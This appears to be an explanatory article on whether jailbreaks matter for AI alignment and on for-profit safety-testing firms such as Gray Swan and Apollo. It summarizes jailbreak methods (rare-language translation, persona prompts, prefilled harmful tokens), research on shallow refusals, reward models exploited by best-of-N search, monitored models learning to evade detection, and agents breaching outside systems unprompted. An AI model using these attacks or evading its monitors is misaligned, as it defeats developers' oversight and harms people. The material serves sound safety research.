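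*How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk, argued that studies of worst-case attacks found by advanced optimization took up too much of the academic literature, without enough thought about whether the attacks mattered for real safety. These studies mostly ignored attackers who work on a model over a long conversation. Many benchmarks also used standards that didn't match current safety policies, so an "attack" could count as successful because models had become less judgmental about which requests to refuse. The criticism applies less to testing companies that use human attackers, because people who persuade a model over many turns are doing what the talk found missing from the research.

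A more moderate position is that labs generally shouldn't put jailbreak robustness above other concerns, except as practice for later problems. Its supporters can accept that robustness will be necessary once models are much better at helping people make biological weapons, but they worry that demanding it sooner will take effort away from larger risks. However, the exception for practice could cover much of what testing companies do, because a lab that has never repaired a model while skilled people were trying to break it is unlikely to cope with a highly intelligent model.

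The opportunity-cost argument also assumes that the people and money would otherwise go to better alignment work. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* gives reasons to doubt this. Investors who would never donate to a non-profit may back a company. Safety companies can also employ people whose skills don't suit independent research and who might otherwise join a firm that ignores alignment. But the post calls it "a serious worry" that product-focused groups may develop ideas that help with current systems but don't scale to more capable ones. It expresses the hope that researchers can detect when an idea stops working and use the failure as evidence.

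The argument therefore applies best to a researcher choosing between a testing company and a career in alignment theory, and hardly at all to a security tester who would otherwise be testing banks' websites.

### What developers intend

The immediate reply to the charge is that one of developers' aims is for their models to refuse to help with mass harm. Sam Marks argued similarly, in a comment on Byrnes's post, that if a developer wants a model never to say anything racist, whatever the input, and a little pressure gets it to do so, the developer has failed at alignment. Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded at alignment. A contributor to *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT* says more harshly that alignment this fragile is "not really alignment at all".

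Defenders of the charge can say that a jailbroken model is only a tool in someone else's hands. In the discussion of *stop posting prompt injections on twitter*, one of them points out that we don't call an image generator misaligned when a person uses it to make fake pornography. That comparison works for tools that do whatever the user wants, but it works badly for a model trained by its developer to decide which requests to grant, because a bad decision is then a failure to do what the model was trained to do.

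The claim that jailbreaks aren't the core of alignment is harder to refute than the claim that they have nothing to do with it, which is wrong. Refusing bad users is only one of the things developers want a model to do, and humans can check whether it does, since an expert can usually recognize a working weapon recipe. A commenter on *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* locates the core problem in areas where humans aren't good supervisors, such as judging a research plan from a system much smarter than they are. Even *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, which takes jailbreaks very seriously as evidence, grants in a footnote that solving them wouldn't show that alignment is easy. Success after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence of that.

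This criticism is strongest against fixes that rely entirely on filters, because filters don't improve the model itself. A classifier that looks for weapon recipes may also miss harmful actions that nobody requested, as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to.

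## The case that jailbreaks show how alignment training fails

People who think jailbreaks matter for alignment can accept that refusing bad users is only a small part of alignment. They value refusal as a test case because developers know exactly what they want the model to do and have tried hard to train it to do so. If training can't reliably teach a model to refuse to help make nerve gas, it may also fail to teach aims that are harder to describe and check.

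### An easy rule that models didn't learn

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* turns this thought into an argument against optimists. Optimists point out that human values appear all over the text that models learn from. They expect a capable model to pick those values up without much trouble, and a more capable one to do so more easily still. The post treats the history of jailbreaking as a test of that prediction:

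1. If the optimists are right, the easiest values to teach should be simple ones that are common in the training data.
2. "Don't help people cause obvious serious harm" is simple and common, and labs reinforce it heavily in later training. They also have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right.
3. Models appear to know that the forbidden requests are bad, and nobody rewarded them for granting such requests.
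4. Models still grant them when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way, for instance in a rare language.
5. So training taught models something other than the intended rule, in a case where it should have been easy.

The post considers only blatantly harmful requests, such as help with hacking a hospital, so that disagreements about what counts as harm can't explain the failures.

The post classifies these failures as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 harmful requests, all in plain English, and rewards it for refusing each one. The lab wants the model to learn "refuse requests that would cause serious harm". But "refuse English requests that look like these" would also produce 10,000 correct refusals, so the rewards don't favour either rule. The lab can't tell which rule the model learned until someone makes the same requests in another language, such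 as Zulu.

Inner misalignment means that the lab rewarded the right behavior but the model still learned the wrong aim. Outer misalignment means that the rewards themselves were wrong, for example if human raters had given good marks to weapon recipes. Raters did not do that, so the post concludes that jailbreaks are inner misalignment.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that values that are easy to learn must also be hard to break. Models refuse nearly all blatantly harmful requests when nobody is trying to trick them, and jailbreakers report the rare wordings that work. An optimist who predicted good behavior only in ordinary use can still hold that view after someone finds an exception by searching for a week. The argument is much stronger against people who expect a model's values to hold up under pressure. Several of the tricks on the post's list also count for a lot by the test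 of effort suggested earlier. Translation, for instance, took hardly any searching to find.

### Who gave the harmful answer?

One commenter thinks the post misidentifies who is answering. A language model learns to continue all sorts of text, so it can play many characters. Later training makes a helpful, harmless assistant the default character, or persona. Many jailbreaks get the model to play someone else, which the commenter says leaves the assistant's values intact. On this view, alignment is a property of each character rather than of the language model as a whole.

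The post's author replied that the model as a whole needs to be safe. If a model contains many personas, optimists have to predict both that developers can easily give the assistant good values and that they can make it so dominant that other personas rarely appear, even under attack. The author considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the prediction about dominance. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence against the prediction about values, since some work without any change of persona. The commenter agreed that developers haven't made the assistant dominant.

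This leaves most of the argument intact but changes the explanation of the failure, and therefore the fix. A lab whose assistant is too easy to replace needs to make it harder to replace, rather than change its values as it would if they were bad.

The same commenter also defended the idea that some jailbroken models are gullible, as in the earlier example of the grandmother's lullaby. A moral excuse can only work on a model that responds to moral reasons, so the success of such excuses suggests that the model has absorbed some morality. This is probably right about some jailbreaks. But the commenter also reports that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. A person moved by a sad story would normally be moved by the same story in other words, so if a paraphrase fails, the jailbreak must depend partly on its exact wording. Some jailbreaks look like gibberish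 and contain no excuse.

### Is it only a robustness failure?

Another objection is that jailbreaks are just one more example of the brittleness already familiar from image classifiers. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes one published defense that had 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The speaker changed one character in the code used to attack it, and accuracy fell to 5%. If networks without any aims fail like this, a jailbreak may not be evidence about a model's aims.

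The post answers in a footnote that brittleness alone doesn't fit models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence for the first part of that claim, that models know the rule. The researchers inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and examined the model's internal state there, meaning the numbers it computes as it writes. As a harmful answer got longer, this state became easier to distinguish from the state during a harmless one. So information about the harm was present in the model while it continued to write.

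This supports the post only up to a point, because researchers can often find information inside a model that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Still, the result suggests that safety training linked recognizing harm too weakly to refusing. That would be fairly good news for developers, because strengthening this link should be easier than teaching a model what harm is.

It also makes the choice between "misaligned" and "brittle" less important. A model can represent what its developer wants fairly accurately but have only a fragile tendency to act on it. Under either label, developers would want to know whether the same fragility affects the model's behavior when nobody is attacking it.

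### What Wolf and colleagues proved

The commenter who raised the persona objection also claimed that mathematicians had proved jailbreaks can't be fixed. The proof is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), and it relies on a precise version of the idea that a model contains several characters.

Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a score for some behavior, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model, before it has read any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

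*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the badly behaved source, *P*₊ is the well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad source, which safety training makes small. The theorem also assumes that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number *γ*, and that the two sources remain distinguishable. They are distinguishable if, for each further sentence written by the bad source, the log probability under the bad source exceeds that under the good one by more than *β* on average.

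A prompt then works like evidence about which source is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favor by roughly *e*^*β*, so a long enough prompt can overcome any starting odds. The theorem says that some prompt of

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences will bring the average score of the model's next sentence below *γ* + *ε*, where *ε* can be as small as you like.

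Suppose the bad source has a weight *α* of one in a billion, *β* is 5, and *ε* is 0.1. The formula gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. If further training made the bad source another billion times rarer, the attacker would need only about four more sentences. So making bad behavior very rare is far from removing it. These values of *α* and *β* are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

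Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its writing as prompts for the original. Their fitted values predicted a switch after about three sentences, close to what they saw. The estimated *β* was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to trigger on purpose.

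The commenter originally said that if a behavior has any chance of occurring, a suitable prompt could make it arbitrarily close to certain. After another reader called the proof silly, the commenter reread the paper and withdrew that claim.

The theorem's conclusion is indeed weaker. It guarantees only that an attacker can push the model's average score down to about *γ*. If *γ* is −0.2, the model might still produce plenty of good sentences among the bad ones. The scores also apply to one sentence at a time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get several pages of correct instructions for making a weapon.

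The critical reader also objected that a harmful input can exist even if finding it is impractical, just as a password exists even if guessing it would take too long. Wolf and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they built prompts that worked. But their theorem covers only a model with fixed weights, used on its own. It doesn't apply to a model with a classifier that checks its answers, and they recommend methods that control a model while it runs. The commenter likewise thought the proof might not apply to a model with added monitoring.

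### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identifies something close to the wrong rule that models had learned. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

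The researchers then gave the instructions to the version of the model without safety training, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. The model continued the apology the way such sentences usually continue in its training text, without having learned anything new about harm. A lab could therefore get most of the refusals it wants by training a model only in how to begin its answers.

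The model's developer wanted it not to give harmful answers, but safety training seems to have produced a model that usually doesn't start them and often continues them once started. Qi and colleagues compared how the model predicted each token of a harmful answer with and without safety training. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were similar further into the answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

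This one weakness helps explain several attacks that others had found separately, including computer-optimized strings of characters. To repair it, the researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway through and becomes a refusal. Harmful continuations fell to 2.8% after five supplied tokens and 4.5% after 40. On one standard set of requests, the optimized strings still succeeded 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6%. The model became only slightly less useful.

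Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training has such a shallow effect. The lab trains on the whole refusal, but most of the learning happens at the start, because training changes a model most where it assigns a low probability to the right token. Suppose that before this training, a model gives "I" a 1% chance of being the first word. The push towards that token is proportional to the remaining 99%. Once the answer says "I cannot help with", the model might already give the next word a 95% chance, so the push is proportional to only 5%.

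Their proof assumes that the untrained model becomes almost certain of each later token. When they measured two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but only to around 50%, so the proof describes an extreme version of what happens. Lyu and colleagues also argue that deeper refusals aren't enough, and that a model should learn to recover from a harmful turn anywhere in its answer.

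Later methods reach deeper into answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and, in total, suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large change throughout answers to harmful requests and little change elsewhere. These results show that safety training doesn't have to be shallow, but they come from people testing their own methods, and a large change in probabilities doesn't guarantee resistance to untried attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still describes safety training in current models as shallow. It proposes having the model assess a request before committing to an answer.

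Training models to reason at length before answering does not seem to have solved this problem. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would finally refuse or answer from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

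The reasoning that followed rarely changed the outcome. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be reasonable when a request is obvious. The more worrying result is that a model could write what looked like second thoughts after its decision was settled.

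*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by switching off the neurons that two older models needed for reasoning. The models then reasoned worse but kept their safety behavior, which suggests that refusal was a habit separate from reasoning. The models in these two studies are much weaker than the best current ones, so the results may not apply to those.

This research is the best evidence that jailbreaks can teach developers about training, but it required more than collecting jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues also had to compare the model, token by token, with the version from before alignment training, which an outside company that sees only a model's answers couldn't have done.

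### Holding the assistant in place

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the persona explanation directly. The researchers had each of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and give 1,200 answers in each role. They averaged the model's internal activity across the roles and subtracted this from the average for its ordinary assistant persona. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual self.

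They then used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask a model to take on a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the persona, the same questions got harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the researchers artificially pushed the models towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful answers became much less common. The models usually still discussed the topic but gave a harmless response.

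The commenter who said that a different persona was answering had a point, at least for this kind of jailbreak. Lu and colleagues also found that the axis already exists in models without assistant training, where it favors helpful characters such as therapists and consultants. This gives optimists some support, because the models had learned from ordinary text what a helpful person is like, but assistant training had tied them only loosely to that character.

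The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. With a minimum of 5, the method raises a position of 2 to 5 and leaves a position of 8 alone. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is a partial defense, and it works while the model is running rather than by retraining it.

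The finding most relevant to alignment is that the three models could drift away from the assistant persona without any jailbreak. The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the AI's own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap in place, it recognized the distress instead.

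Here the weakness that jailbreakers exploit also produced bad behavior that nobody was trying to cause. This is much better evidence that jailbreaks are relevant to alignment than a list of jailbreaks, which can show only what happens under attack. Still, a model's distance from its assistant persona doesn't determine how harmful it is. In one experiment, a model playing an angel was about as far from its normal persona as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The users were also simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model. A model that drifts out of character is also quite different from one that deliberately pursues an aim of its own.

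### When the attacker is the model in training

Jailbreaks are also relevant to alignment because labs use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. People can't grade every answer a model gives in training, so labs often train a reward model to imitate human judgements. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. FAR.AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), argues that this makes the main model an attacker. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, the main model can score highly by producing them.

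*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the adversary may be a "relatively stupid optimization process". Training changes the main model in whatever direction raises the score, even if no human intends the change and the model has no plan.

As an invented example, suppose a lab wants short, accurate summaries of medical papers. The real quality of a summary runs from 0 to 10, and the reward model judges 99% of summaries perfectly. The other 1% contain the false claim "All figures double-checked". Their real quality is 2, but the reward model gives them 12. The lab has the main model write several summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the quality of the ordinary summaries is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the averages come out as follows:

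| Summaries to choose from | Chance that a false claim wins | Average score from the reward model | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 12.0 | 2.1 |

Choosing among 10 summaries works well. With 100, the lab does slightly worse than if it had taken the first summary it got, and with 500 it nearly always picks a bad one. The reward model's score keeps rising, so a lab that watched only the score would think the summaries were improving. The results get worse because the lab searches hard enough to find the reward model's mistakes, as a jailbreaker does with a chatbot, not because the reward model becomes less accurate.

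*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between raising reward and staying close to the original model. But the limits it derives assume an ideal, or "gold", reward model. A lab has only an imperfect substitute, so a more efficient search for high reward may also find the substitute's mistakes more efficiently.

Monitors have a similar problem. A lab may use one model to watch another for signs of sabotage. If the lab then trains the watched model until the alarms stop, the model could learn to avoid sabotage or to avoid detection, since either would stop the alarms. Dan H, who posts the AI Safety Newsletter on the Effective Altruism and alignment forums, recalls writing some years ago that "these monitoring systems need to be robust to adversaries".

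The lab in the example could reduce the danger by having people check the top-scoring summaries, notice the false claim and correct the reward model before training continues. The reward model would then need to withstand only a limited search between corrections. Some other methods train the model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so there is no separate reward model to exploit.

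Both remedies depend on people recognizing bad answers, which gets harder as AI systems come to know more than their supervisors. Labs hope to have AI systems help judge the answers, but then the main model can exploit those helpers. The case for robust overseers is therefore strongest for future systems, which are the ones that critics of jailbreak testing say they worry about.

Robustness may also be more manageable than it looked in 2023. Dan H later wrote that robustness had turned out to be "much more tractable" for language models than for image classifiers. He and his colleagues needed about a week to break one of their own new defenses by hand.

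This gives testing companies a stronger claim to relevance than a collection of forbidden answers does. A company that finds ways past a classifier is already attacking an AI overseer, and a lab could hire it to attack reward models and monitors too. But training can search through far more answers than a crowd of contestants can, and it may find mistakes by the overseer that no person would think of. So the company would need automated attackers that optimize directly against the overseer's score, and the lab would have to give it access to that score.

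## The case for selling safety testing as a business

Attacking reward models and monitors as hard as training does would take a lot of computing power and skilled labor. Supporters of safety businesses think customers could pay for both. They argue that a company can attract money, data and staff that charities and universities can't, and use them to make AI safer. That could be true even if jailbreaks have little to do with the core alignment problem.

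### Revenue instead of grants

Eric Ho, an entrepreneur, left the recruiting company he had co-founded because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In late 2023 he published *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, which included an early proposal for "red-teaming as a service". Software companies already pay for penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into their systems. Ho expected companies that build or use language models to pay for similar attacks on the models. His proposed startup would train the best automated attacker it could, employ the best human attackers and charge clients a subscription. Gray Swan now sells a very similar service.

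Ho thought this service would mostly test for misuse and make models harder to jailbreak. The long-term benefit would come from the company itself, because a startup that began with short-term safety problems would be well placed to work on long-term ones.

Much of Ho's argument is about money. A company's revenue can grow with the use of AI, while a non-profit is limited to what its donors give. Ho guessed that businesses would put a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI spending into risk and compliance. If they spent $500 billion a year on AI, 5% would be $25 billion. Most of that would probably go on privacy checks and paperwork, though, so a large safety market doesn't guarantee much money for alignment. Ho thought the labs were a small market for services like red teaming, with a few valuable contracts.

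Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, warned in reply that a company might start out evaluating the most advanced models, then notice that only a few organizations build them, while many more would pay for tests of ordinary applications. He also feared that each step towards profit would be easy to justify at the time.

### Products that carry over to stronger AI

Two years later Hobbhahn turned Apollo into a for-profit company. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) explains when he thinks this is a good idea. He defines AGI as AI that could competently run a research project that would take a human expert six months or more. In his view, a worthwhile product should speed up safety work more than general AI development. There should also be a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI, and improving it for customers should make the most advanced systems safer too.

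Hobbhahn includes automated red teaming among the promising fields and Gray Swan among the promising companies. But he thinks the problems that matter for AGI safety are mostly separate from those that matter to most customers, and he puts jailbreaks in the second group. A safety researcher wants to know whether an AI inside a lab is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, while a typical business wants a model that doesn't leak private data and that strangers can't jailbreak.

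Some solutions serve both groups, however. A company that builds a reliable monitor to catch data leaks could adapt it to look for sabotage. Access controls that stop dishonest employees from reaching sensitive files would also restrict a misaligned AI.

Jailbreak testing partly fits this pattern. To search for sabotage, a company could keep most of an automated attacker and replace the judge that scores each attempt. But building the new judge is the hard part, because recognizing a research result that an AI has subtly spoiled is much harder than recognizing a weapon recipe. A filter trained on weapon recipes would carry over even less.

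Hobbhahn admits that his argument depends almost entirely on how much of today's safety work carries over to AGI. He expects AGI to come from some version of today's methods, and says his argument shouldn't convince anyone who thinks AGI safety requires a theoretical breakthrough. He is also less sure that it applies to superintelligence. So he and the critics who call jailbreak testing irrelevant agree more than they seem to. They disagree mainly about what future AI will be like, and no one can settle that by looking at a company's sales.

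### Data, integration and staff

A company whose product runs inside its customers' systems can see failures that a laboratory experiment would miss. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought monitoring products could find many reproducible examples of misalignment in realistic tasks, which researchers badly need. An example might contain a client's private code, a problem the commenter thought companies could get around, but not easily.

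Supporters also compare AI safeguards to fraud prevention. A card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network before it reaches the bank, and any of them can stop a suspicious transaction. A request to an AI application may also pass through several companies' software before it reaches the lab's model. Selling safeguards to these companies could protect people sooner than publishing research and hoping that someone uses it. Once a safeguard is on sale, a government can require companies to have one.

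The case for selling safety testing as a business is good for protection against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It is much weaker for misalignment that appears inside a lab before release, because customers' filters don't run on unreleased models.

A company also gets feedback from sales. If nobody wants its product, it runs out of money, whereas a grant-funded project can spend years on the wrong problem. But a sale only shows that a customer wanted the product. A bank can tell whether a filter annoys its users, but not whether the same technique would control a much more capable AI.

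Finally, staff at safety startups learn to run teams and build working products. If the company does well, early employees may have money to invest in other safety work or give away. Hobbhahn argues that ordinary businesses, even if they would provide all this once it is profitable, would come too late because they react to harms that have already happened. He also argues that they would struggle without people who have thought about AGI risks for years.

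### What customers pay for

The most obvious objection is that customers pay to avoid embarrassment, and a model that never embarrasses them could still have bad aims. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), a conversation at a FAR.AI event, the Gray Swan co-founder says that labs buy the company's assessment tools, while the market for its protective products is mainly other businesses. He gives the example of a customer service company that doesn't want its chatbot to start writing code for people. Keeping a chatbot on topic helps the business but provides almost no evidence about what the model is trying to do.

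Kolter described three concerns that he expects to become pressing in turn: outsiders manipulating AI systems, users misusing them, and AI systems escaping human control. His own academic work is mostly on manipulation and misuse. He thinks progress there makes loss of control somewhat less likely, because a system that follows directions better is easier to control, but he said it wasn't the solution to that problem. That seems about right, and it is a much smaller claim than saying robustness work solves alignment.

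Labs do buy some work on misalignment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on tests of capabilities and safeguards, and a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. But OpenAI gives Apollo and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access to models' written reasoning so that they can look for deception. Apollo Research (2026) cites fast-growing demand for its safety research and evaluations as a reason for becoming a company. So a market exists, although only a few labs can buy tests of unreleased frontier models.

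Because there are so few labs, testing companies tend to drift toward other customers. Suppose a company has ten employees, two for each of five labs. It then hires 90 more to protect shopping and banking assistants. Lab work falls from the whole business to a tenth of it, though the labs get as much testing as before. They might get better testing if the new profits pay for better tools. But managers will spend most of their time on the other 90 people, and investors will mostly judge the company by the revenue those people bring in.

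Customers can also push a company towards making AI more capable. Hobbhahn describes an organization that sells safety evaluations to labs, which then ask for capability evaluations and training environments because these are worth more to them. The company can tell itself that the extra income will pay for safety work later, and sometimes it will. One commenter endorsed this strategy, arguing that successful startups usually change direction, so founders should build whatever sells and return to safety with more money. That may be good business advice, but outsiders can't tell whether a company following it has set safety aside temporarily or for good.

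Apollo has tried to protect itself against drifting from its mission. It became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and put its product work in a separate team. It also reserved one of its three board seats for an independent "mission director", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and plans to reserve a second when the board grows to six. Mission directors can raise concerns, but they will be a minority on the board both before and after it grows, so their influence depends on what other powers they have.

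### Safer products and faster labs

Another objection is that fixing visible faults helps labs sell AI and therefore build more powerful AI sooner. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked whether a company that cared only about profit would build the same monitors. If so, the monitors might mostly make AI more reliable at commercial work, which might lead people to use it more. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would probably make AI more useful to customers, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since labs already employ hundreds of people to do that.

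The commenter wasn't satisfied, because more useful products also make it more profitable to develop the next model. Kolter gave this objection some support in 2025 when he called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption of agents". If so, a company that helps prevent it should expect more people to use agents.

Supporters of safety startups answer that money and national rivalry drive the race between labs, which would continue without testers. This is plausible, but if testing companies have too little influence to speed the labs up, they may also have too little to make them much safer. The two effects needn't be equal, though, since one good test could prevent a serious accident without doing much for sales. A company that wants credit for safety should be able to point to such findings.

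### Gray Swan's ties to the labs

Testing companies also depend on the labs they judge. Gray Swan advertises its lab customers as a mark of quality in the headline of a funding announcement. Winning such customers is decent evidence of technical skill, but it doesn't show that a tester would publish a result that hurt one of them.

Kolter is the clearest case of overlapping roles. Besides advising Gray Swan, he sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Fortune (2024) reported that Kolter would chair the committee and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left it, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest. O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025) reports that a year later California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight an important part of their agreements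 to let OpenAI restructure. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Kolter helps oversee safety at OpenAI, which is a customer of Gray Swan, the company he co-founded. OpenAI disclosed his Gray Swan role when it announced his appointment, which lets people judge the conflict but doesn't remove it. Gray Swan might hesitate to criticize OpenAI, or OpenAI might favor Gray Swan over a better tester. Other labs also have to trust Gray Swan with unreleased models while one of its founders serves a competitor. There is no public evidence that any of this has gone wrong, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind still use the company.

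Kolter's experience at breaking models is also a good reason to have him on the committee. In 2023 his team developed automated ways of getting past language models' safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice. An explicit rule about when Kolter steps aside would still help. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a US government adviser, was joining the committee. It said that in his government work he would stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The announcement names Kolter as chair but doesn't mention Gray Swan.

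Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder, gave up his shares to address a conflict of interest. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits of large AI models. Pirate Wires (2024) argued that he could profit from a market his own organization was helping to create.

Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's work, checking whether a lab had done what it claimed rather than whether its tests were good enough. He also said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need data from a tool like Gray Swan's Shade. Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would sell or give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial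 conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, as Fortune later noted.

Giving up the stake removed Hendrycks's direct financial interest, though probably not his attachment to the company. Pirate Wires also had a point about data, since Gray Swan now markets its tests to businesses with an upcoming audit. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when so few people know how to test these models. Governments need those people's advice on which tests to require, and the same people are likely to own or work for the companies that would supply the tests.

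### Prizes and private tests

Labs help fund Gray Swan's public contests, and a sponsor could prefer rules that make its model look good. The *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, had fairly strong protections against this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the prizes, but the contest kept the models anonymous. The Institute was the main sponsor and, according to Gray Swan's results summary, handled every manual review of a disputed attack. The Institute's American counterpart helped with the judging.

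Labs can also help write up the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a study of a large public contest on indirect prompt injection, lists nine authors (including Kolter) under Gray Swan, 17 under OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and five under the British and American government institutes. Lab employees can correct technical mistakes, and the government authors provide some outside scrutiny. But more than half the authors work for companies that build AI models, so the study is a collaboration with the industry rather than an independent assessment of it.

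Private tests have fewer protections. The contract excerpts from OpenAI make both the findings and the terms of the agreement confidential. One excerpt has looser rules for work on the publicly released version of a model, and ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Several outside assessors have published reports after OpenAI reviewed them. Readers can assess those reports, but can't tell how many others were never published or what OpenAI asked the testers to change.

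Another conflict may arise when a tester also sells repairs. On its sales page for labs, Gray Swan offers training that changes a model's weights to make its safety behavior harder to remove. If a lab bought this training and then hired Gray Swan to test the result, the company would be testing its own work. The lab could avoid the problem by hiring someone else for the final test.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded a non-profit to promote independent audits, thinks the deeper problem is that outside testing is voluntary. He told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces labs to work with outside experts, so "they kind of write their own rules." A lab can decline to hire a tester again. It can also choose its testers and limit what they examine, and it could still do both if they refused payment.

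### Paid and unpaid testers

Apollo and METR protect their independence in different ways. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should generally charge a fair market price, as they do in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on results and any other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in an organization can't take part in evaluating it. Gray Swan could answer some of the concerns about Kolter by publishing a similar rule that also covers board seats.

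METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on labs for access to their models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR acknowledged in a fundraising appeal that free access creates a conflict of interest. She also said METR would accept donations from individual lab employees, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. METR now declines donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its donation page.

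Diversifying can also protect a paid tester. In the earlier example, losing one of five labs would cost the ten-person company a fifth of its revenue, assuming each employee brings in the same amount. After it grew to 100 people, losing a lab would cost it only a fiftieth. Selling to banks and shops could therefore make the company freer to criticize labs, but also give it less reason to specialize in testing them.

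Testers that don't charge for their work have to raise money elsewhere. Barnes says METR competes directly with labs for researchers, and that rapidly rising salaries at AI companies limit how many it can hire.

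## Whether resistance to jailbreaks comes from smarter models or from targeted effort

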